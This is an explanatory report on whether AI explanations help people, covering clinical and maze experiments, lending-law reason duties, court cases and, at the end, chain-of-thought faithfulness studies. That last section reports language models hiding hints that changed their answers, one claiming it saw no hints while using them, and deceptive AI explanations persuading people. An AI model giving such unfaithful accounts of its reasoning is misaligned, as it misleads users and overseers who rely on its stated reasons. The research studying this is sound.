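The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, an improvement that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations are therefore very unlikely to have cancelled the harm, but they may have removed a fair part of it or none.

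This resembles the situation described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in which a trained person uses the available tools to interpret an output and notice a malfunction. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem arises because the clinician has "to understand what the explanation is communicating". Data scientists often misread the charts their own tools produce, so doctors with less training in machine learning probably misread them sometimes too.

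A smaller experiment without deliberate bias also found little benefit from explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with an AI prediction. When they also saw a SmoothGrad map of the important pixels, they were right 88.5% of the time, not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

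### When checking becomes easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations did help people catch the AI's errors. They argue that people often over-rely on AI, meaning they accept its answer when it is wrong, because checking takes effort, and that an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier.

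In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits from a maze was the real one. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anybody who followed it could see the error.

In the first study, which had 340 participants, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and tedious to solve alone, by an estimated 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). Accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis.

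Two further studies changed how easy the explanation was to check:

- **Written directions.** Another 170 people got the path in words, such as "left, up, right". They over-relied more than people with highlighted paths, and no less than people who had no explanation.
- **An obvious error.** For 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong answer, though a group that small can't establish that nobody ever would.

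These results are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because people can see from the maze itself whether the highlighted path is a valid solution. A lending manager who reads that income contributed −17.5 to a score has no similar way to check that number. An explanation that quoted the salary on file would be more like the highlighted path, because the manager could compare it with a payslip.

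*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation that fits this distinction. Participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less. This doesn't establish a cause, because people who already trusted the system may have preferred its explanations.

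Explanations may help novices more, since novices find it harder to check the AI's output. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring decisions, concludes that explanations can improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, so people have no chart to misread. But a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

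Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before but were not dealers. Each judged 16 cars with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got written explanations.

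Explanations raised accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that was not significant. So the explanations made people agree with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only a quarter of the time, explanations would have slightly lowered their accuracy. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

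Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This made them follow the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and they overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. The increase in following advice came from cars where the two verdicts agreed. People took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had made sure it was right equally often when the verdicts conflicted.

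Showing people the probability that an AI's answer is right may be more useful than giving them an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared the two using visual puzzles. People shown language-model explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people shown the predicted probability recovered from 37.5%. However, those shown the probability agreed with correct answers less often (75.8% against 84.2%). Participants rated the probability as significantly clearer than the explanations. Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers found no statistical evidence that adding a probability or an explanation raised accuracy further.

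The most favourable recent result comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three groups got, respectively, a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

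Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The 95% interval for the advantage over a diagnosis alone runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the benefit could be tiny or very large.

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but their data only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the standard output, and 80.0% with the list of five diagnoses. The step-by-step format looked much better only when compared with the list.

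GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the standard output. Among cases where its advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. However, that comparison leaves out some of the cases where advice mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped radiologists catch its mistakes.

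In a preregistered experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive AI-written explanations were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. An explanation can also mislead an expert without being deliberately deceptive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 made people defer to wrong recommendations because they took fluency as a sign of competence.

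### The average effect

An experiment on whether explanations help needs a group that sees the AI's predictions without them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an early example, compared participants who worked with no AI, with predictions alone, or with predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the study found no further improvement from adding explanations.

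Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies from 27 articles. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations}-\text{average accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

Haag also applied a small correction for studies with few participants.

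| Comparison | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, low-risk-of-bias studies only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, high-risk-of-bias studies only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
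| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with no help involved 4,589 people, and the comparison with AI alone involved 7,706. An effect of 0.09 is very small. In the used-car experiment, where the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, it would equal about one percentage point. The better studies found an even smaller average effect, which is compatible with no effect at all. Most of the gain in the first row comes from the AI's predictions, so a company that advertises it as the benefit of explanations is overstating what they contribute.

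The type of explanation made no significant difference either. This gives a developer no reason to expect better decisions from counterfactuals than from attributions, or the reverse, though the intervals are too wide to prove that counterfactuals are as good.

Haag thinks the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task, as the mazes suggest. That may be right, but the combined data offer little support for it. Chance did not account for about half the variation between results, but this share fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results. Most of the remaining results are consistent with one small effect, though this may be because few studies use explanations that make checking much easier.

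*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises a broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 74 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These results did not change when people were given explanations.

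These averages measure only the quality of decisions, and they show that people given explanations rarely decide much better. They don't show whether explanations help people predict a model's output, because Haag excluded experiments that tested this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the clearest benefit on that task.

### What the experiments leave out

Some studies can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians follow the advice more often raises their accuracy, even an explanation that contains no useful information.

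Most of the tasks were also short, and the participants had little at stake. The used-car study took a median of 17 minutes and paid £2.50, and the maze studies generally paid $4 for 20 minutes. A single session can't show whether a lending manager who sees thousands of applications will learn where a model tends to fail, or will get bored and stop reading the explanations.

In a fourth maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and those offered the higher bonus over-relied on the AI less. Staff whose decisions have real consequences might therefore be more careful than paid volunteers, unless a heavy workload leaves them too little time to check carefully.

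The largest gap in this evidence is about the people affected by a decision. Participants in these experiments priced apartments, diagnosed patients or solved mazes, and most of them could accept or reject the AI's advice. A refused loan applicant instead has to find out whether the bank's decision was wrong and then persuade somebody to change it. The applicant also knows things that the bank may not, such as their real salary, so an explanation that doesn't help a lending manager could still help the applicant find a mistake in the file.

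Researchers could test directly whether explanations help people by giving them refusal letters, some based on a false record or an unlawful reason, and varying whether the letter contains no explanation, an uninformative one or a real one. They could then count how many people found the error, how many wasted effort contesting a correct decision, and how many got a wrong one reversed.

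## What explanation duties have produced in deployed systems

The longest-running explanation duty in practice requires American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 after hearings about practices such as requiring single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) recount in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*. Congress amended the act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons, hoping that this would make them less likely to discriminate and that applicants could use the reasons to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

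The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. A lender has 30 days to respond to a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This amounts to a faithfulness requirement, and it is more explicit than anything in the explanation articles of the EU AI Act.

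The commentary sets much looser requirements for content. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a letter can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, both of which suit a points system. The lender calculates, for each factor $j$,

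$$d_j=\bar{s}_j-s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the applicant's points for that factor and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average in a comparison group. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The comparison group can be either the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants.

The choice of group can change the letter. Suppose a lender has a pass mark of 60 and gives two reasons for each refusal:

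| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 33 | 18 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 61 | 21 | 75 | 35 |

The lender's letter gives debts and length of residence as the reasons if it compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and payment history and debts if it compares the applicant with everybody. Both letters are true and comply with the rules. The letter based on people who barely passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify, but the applicant has no way to know which comparison the lender made.

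A machine-learning model may not award separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an explanation method. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* expects explanations of individual decisions to be the main technique behind these letters. A lender might proceed as follows:

1. Compute a feature attribution, such as SHAP values, for the applicant's score.
2. Discard the features that helped the applicant.
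3. Combine closely related features, such as several measures of late payment.
4. Rank what remains and keep up to four items.
5. Translate each item into a phrase that a customer can understand.

With SHAP, choosing the reference data means choosing the comparison group. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. But a complex model may have no table of points to compare the results with.

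FinRegLab's tests showed that similarly accurate models can give the same applicant different reasons. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* warns that retraining a model on new data can also change the reasons. It recommends testing explanations for stability and using models with built-in constraints. Several of its authors worked for a lender or for companies that sell such tools, but the warning about retraining does little to serve their commercial interests.

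BankersOnline, a trade site, advises lenders that buy a score from a credit bureau to buy the reasons for the score too. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score they used, or five in some cases. Under the CFPB's commentary, those factors don't satisfy ECOA because they explain the bureau's score and not the lender's decision.

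### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, covers lenders whose algorithms, including machine learning models, are too complex for them to identify why they refused someone. The CFPB concluded that these lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

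A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with the sample letter that many lenders use. The letter lists 23 reasons and leaves space for one more, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' limits because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

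On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025): it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anybody's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes legal guides for consumer lawyers, points out in a 2025 piece of the same title that the notice did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

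The legal duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones. But the withdrawal removed explicit statements that complexity does not excuse lenders from the duty and that they must validate post-hoc explanations. The CFPB also announced that it would not prioritise action against companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce the law.

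Two rule changes followed in 2026. In April the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as people of one race. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The summary on the CFPB's Regulation B page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no change to the letters, but the rule makes some accurate reasons less useful. An applicant who learns that a lender penalises a profession may suspect that this disproportionately excludes women, but the CFPB no longer regards that as a violation of ECOA. Courts may disagree. Kumar and colleagues report that federal courts had consistently accepted such claims since the 1980s.

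The other change came in May, when the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Researchers could have used those data to look for lenders that gave nearly everyone the same reason.

### What a refused applicant can do with the reasons

An applicant whose letter lists "length of residence" learns which factor counted. The lender doesn't have to state the value on file, whether a longer or shorter residence would have been better, or how much the factor mattered, so the applicant can predict very little about the next application. An applicant who suspects an error might ask the lender to check its records, but can't know whether they are wrong without seeing the data.

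Credit reports provide better evidence that people can act on what they learn. Lenders that refuse someone because of a report must disclose that they used it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors. In a study that the FTC sent to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their reports with the researchers' help. About 26% disputed a potentially important error, 21% got something corrected, and 13% saw a credit score change. For 5%, the change was large enough that they might have qualified for cheaper credit. These people had expert help and had not necessarily been refused a loan, so ordinary applicants may do worse. The study tested access to data, not the list of reasons.

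This access doesn't cover everything a lender might use. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the rights of a borrower refused over their rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. Colorado will soon go further than the federal rules. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 the law will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies. Someone whose salary is wrong in the file is likely to find this more useful than another reason in the letter. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules extending the law's definition of financial services to those two activities.

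There is much less evidence that the listed reasons help people qualify later. In FinRegLab's tests, a company's reasons often had nothing in common with the changes it recommended to the same applicant. The letters are also a weak tool for proving discrimination, because an applicant with four accurate reasons still doesn't know whether the lender approved similar people of another race. Kumar and colleagues explain that data on applicants' race and sex are generally unavailable outside mortgage lending, partly because Regulation B limits lenders' collection of them.

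The duty may still have discouraged lenders from discriminating before anyone applied, which was one of its original aims. That effect is hard to measure because nearly every American lender has had the same duty for decades, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### Requests that produce nothing useful

Public bodies in the United States have a different kind of explanation duty, which comes from public-records laws and the constitutional right to a fair procedure. They often buy their software, so the vendor knows more about it than they do. In practice, these duties fail when the body discloses nothing, discloses information that doesn't answer the question, or gives an explanation that nobody can check. A stricter duty to disclose would mainly help with the first of these problems.

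In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much public-records laws reveal about prediction programs used by governments. They sent 42 requests to state and local bodies in 23 states about six programs, in areas such as policing, pretrial release and child welfare, to learn what policy choices the programs contained and whether the programs worked.

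Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both the rules its program used and substantial detail about how the developers arrived at them. That is one useful answer in 42, although some other bodies sent partial information. University researchers built the county's program, which helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate.

Some bodies refused because the vendor claimed trade secrets, but Brauneis and Goodman considered missing records a bigger obstacle. Many governments had never recorded what they wanted the program to achieve or how they had tested it, so they had no such documents to release under a records law. Their contractors had also not given them enough information about how the program was developed.

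The law's wording may matter less than the people who apply it. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same public-records request to 248 state agencies and found that the strictness of a state's law only partly explained what agencies disclosed. An agency's function, mission and leadership also mattered. Their study is about public records in general, so it can't show how agencies treat requests about algorithms. *Transparency’s AI Problem* proposes that agencies act earlier, when they buy a system, by considering a vendor's openness alongside its price and making data sharing a condition of the contract.

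Duties to publish information without waiting for a request have had similar results. British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records by January 2025. In New York City, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a bias audit and tell candidates about the tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law.

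European access requests have also produced incomplete answers. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Jacob Dexe and colleagues recruited insurance customers in five countries to ask 26 companies how they set premiums. The responses had omissions, and the researchers suggested that companies might interpret the duty to explain differently because the GDPR's wording varies between languages. Insurers also had less guidance then, because the EU's highest court did not clarify the duty until its Dun & Bradstreet ruling in 2025.

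### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis got some information about the risk score in his case, but not how it was calculated. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested him in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to a fair procedure because the company that made COMPAS kept its calculations secret and he could not challenge them.

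The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the inputs to his COMPAS risk score, since they came from his own answers and his public criminal record. But a score can be wrong even if its inputs are accurate. If COMPAS gave too much weight to something in his past, Loomis could not have found this out by confirming that the event had happened.

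The court did set conditions. A judge may not let the score determine the sentence and must give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Sentencing reports that include COMPAS must also carry written warnings, including that the calculation is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The warnings are accurate and might make judges more cautious, but they don't enable a judge to work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

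### The Houston teachers' case

Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar argument. Their school district bought scores from the software company SAS, whose EVAAS system estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions about dismissing teachers. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, so the district could not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them from the information available.

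In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because a teacher might lose a job over a data or coding error and have no meaningful way to discover it. Correcting an error would also have been difficult, because changing one teacher's score could alter everyone else's. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions.

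The teachers already knew roughly what EVAAS measured, so a general description would not have solved this. They needed enough data and detail to repeat the calculation. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. The remedy was to end the district's policy of dismissing teachers based on scores they could not verify. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to use the scores for dismissals while teachers could not verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

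The two results differed partly because the scores played different roles. The Wisconsin court considered COMPAS one factor among several, while Houston's district had made low scores grounds for dismissal on their own. An organisation might therefore avoid a Houston-style ruling by having a person make the final decision, even if that person nearly always follows the score.

### Explanations that stay inside the company

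Companies often have explanations of their models but don't pass them on. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Most of the deployed explanations they found were for machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Few reached the people the models affected. Some obstacles were technical, such as interviewees' worries that outsiders would mistake a correlation for a cause or that a detailed explanation would leak private information.

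A fallible explanation can still help an engineer find a real fault, because the engineer can test a suspicion raised by a SHAP chart by retraining the model or changing the data. The interviews used a small, non-random sample and took place before language models were widely used.

A larger survey suggests that explanation tools have spread faster than understanding of the systems. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of firms using AI had some method for explaining it, most commonly feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). Yet 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The regulators linked the partial understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers. The figures are self-reported and don't show how many explanations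 reached customers.

### Where duties have helped

The best evidence for explanation duties comes from successful lawsuits. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled for a man whom a car finance company had refused, citing "insufficient" credit references. The court criticised the company for relying on a stock checklist, a practice the CFPB warned against 40 years later. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities sued after the state cut their care budgets using a formula that it at first called a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose the formula. Experts then found that the state had built it on a small set of records with serious errors, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the method violated the right to a fair procedure.

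Neither of these wins, nor the one in Houston, depended on a post-hoc explanation of a complex model. Idaho's formula was simple enough for experts to examine once they had it, and the Houston teachers won their settlement because they could not check their scores. The cases therefore support a right to get enough information to test a decision, or to stop an organisation from relying on a decision nobody can test. They give weaker support for requiring a SHAP chart. They also needed lawyers and experts, and someone refused a credit card is unlikely to hire either.

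Explanation duties can also improve documentation. Lenders often use explanations of their whole model to meet regulators' standards on model risk, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. Regulators can ask for more in return for legal certainty. In 2017 the CFPB told Upstart, an online lender, by letter that it did not intend to take action over the company's use of new kinds of data, including applicants' education. In exchange, Upstart had to report the applications it received, how it decided which to approve and how it limited the risk to consumers. Kumar and colleagues note that advocacy groups objected that the CFPB had not tried to reproduce the company's fairness analysis. Such documents help only if someone with access to the model checks them.

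The need to give reasons has probably influenced how some lenders and credit bureaus build models too. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, developed a neural network for credit scoring that can generate the required reasons because it has monotonic constraints, meaning that raising a given feature can move the score in only one direction. If more debt can only lower the score, applicants can't lower their score by paying off debt while everything else stays the same. An ordinary neural network doesn't guarantee this, even when "debts" is an accurate reason for the refusal.

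## Explaining language models: their own accounts and their internals

A constraint such as "more debt can only lower the score" requires debt to be a numeric input. Suppose the bank instead gives a language model the applicant's whole file, including bank statements, some emails and a letter about a gap in employment, and asks for a memo recommending a decision. The file is 2,000 words long and the memo is 300. Most explanation methods that work on credit scores are hard to apply here.

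### Why methods for tables fit poorly

LIME and SHAP can treat each word as a feature, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Removing "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses the sentence. The applicant's salary may appear in the letter, on a payslip and in three bank statements, so removing one mention may change nothing even if salary decided the case. There are also far too many combinations of words to test, since the number of groups that 2,000 words can form has 603 digits. Treating whole documents as features makes the calculation manageable, but it can't show the applicant what in the letter counted against them.

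The output is just as awkward. SHAP, LIME and gradients all explain a number, so a developer has to find a number that stands for the memo. The usual choice is the probability of the words the model wrote:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the file and $y_t$ is the memo's $t$-th word. (Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) Explaining every word of the memo by every word of the file takes 600,000 numbers. Many of them would concern grammar, because each word also depends on the words the model has already written. The model could also have recommended refusal in many other ways, so the probability of this wording differs from the probability that the model recommends refusal.

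This is worse for agents, which are models that take a series of actions using software tools. An agent might search a company register, open a document because of what it found there, and then email the applicant. If a developer removes one line from the file to see whether it mattered, the agent may open a different document, which changes everything it reads afterwards. Developers also usually let models choose words partly at random, so two runs on the same file can differ.

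Counterfactual explanations carry over better to language models. The bank can change the salary everywhere in the file, run the model 50 times on each version, and compare how often it recommends refusal. But someone has to guess which fact to change, and the obvious source of guesses is the model's own account of its reasons.

### Hints that change the answer

A language model can write its reasons before or after answering. Text that works through a problem before the answer is called a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. The model uses its chain of thought as input when producing the answer, so the text can influence the result, which a justification written afterwards can't do. But the model also uses the original question as input, and the chain of thought need not mention everything that affected the answer.

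To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They select the cases where the model switches to that answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one condition, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% across 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found one that mentioned the bias.

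Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. Rewarding the model for correct answers modestly increased how often it mentioned the hints it used, but the rate then levelled off. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from this line of research in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but still gave the hinted answer.

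Newer models acknowledge hints at higher rates, though partly because researchers measured the rates differently. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted them.

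DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure counted any phrase from a set list as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

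| What the hint was | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

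A model passes the phrase test if it writes "the professor thinks B, but I'll work it out" and then answers B, even though a reader would wrongly conclude that it ignored the professor. The bank therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim that a model's reasoning is "97% faithful" unless the vendor explains what it counted as faithful.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, this time using only keywords to detect mentions of the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, against 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a reply of "B" gives no reasons at all. But the gap matters to anyone who sees only the reply, as a refused applicant normally would.

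### Hints that arrive through a tool

A lending agent would usually come across an improper influence in the material it reads, perhaps an old email in which a manager complains about self-employed customers, rather than in the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, for views on questions such as whether a county board should resettle Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

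Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. They then measured how often an answer followed the user's preference while the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

$$\text{unrecorded}=\text{followed}\times(1-\text{recorded})$$

If a model follows the preference in half of all cases and records the decision in 40% of those, it follows the preference without recording the decision in 30% of all cases (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

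All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than through a message, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models, sometimes only because they began to omit more when the preference came through a message.

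These results weaken the case for banks relying on an agent's reasoning as a record, because such an agent also reads files through tools. However, another language model judged every transcript, and a second judge agreed with it substantially but not perfectly. Neither this study nor Young's tested the leading closed models, for which there is less evidence. Still, GPT-5.2's inconsistent principle about swerving cars shows that a recent closed model can also give a reason that didn't decide its answer.

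### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole design of these experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can't list everything that affected a large network, so an account that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

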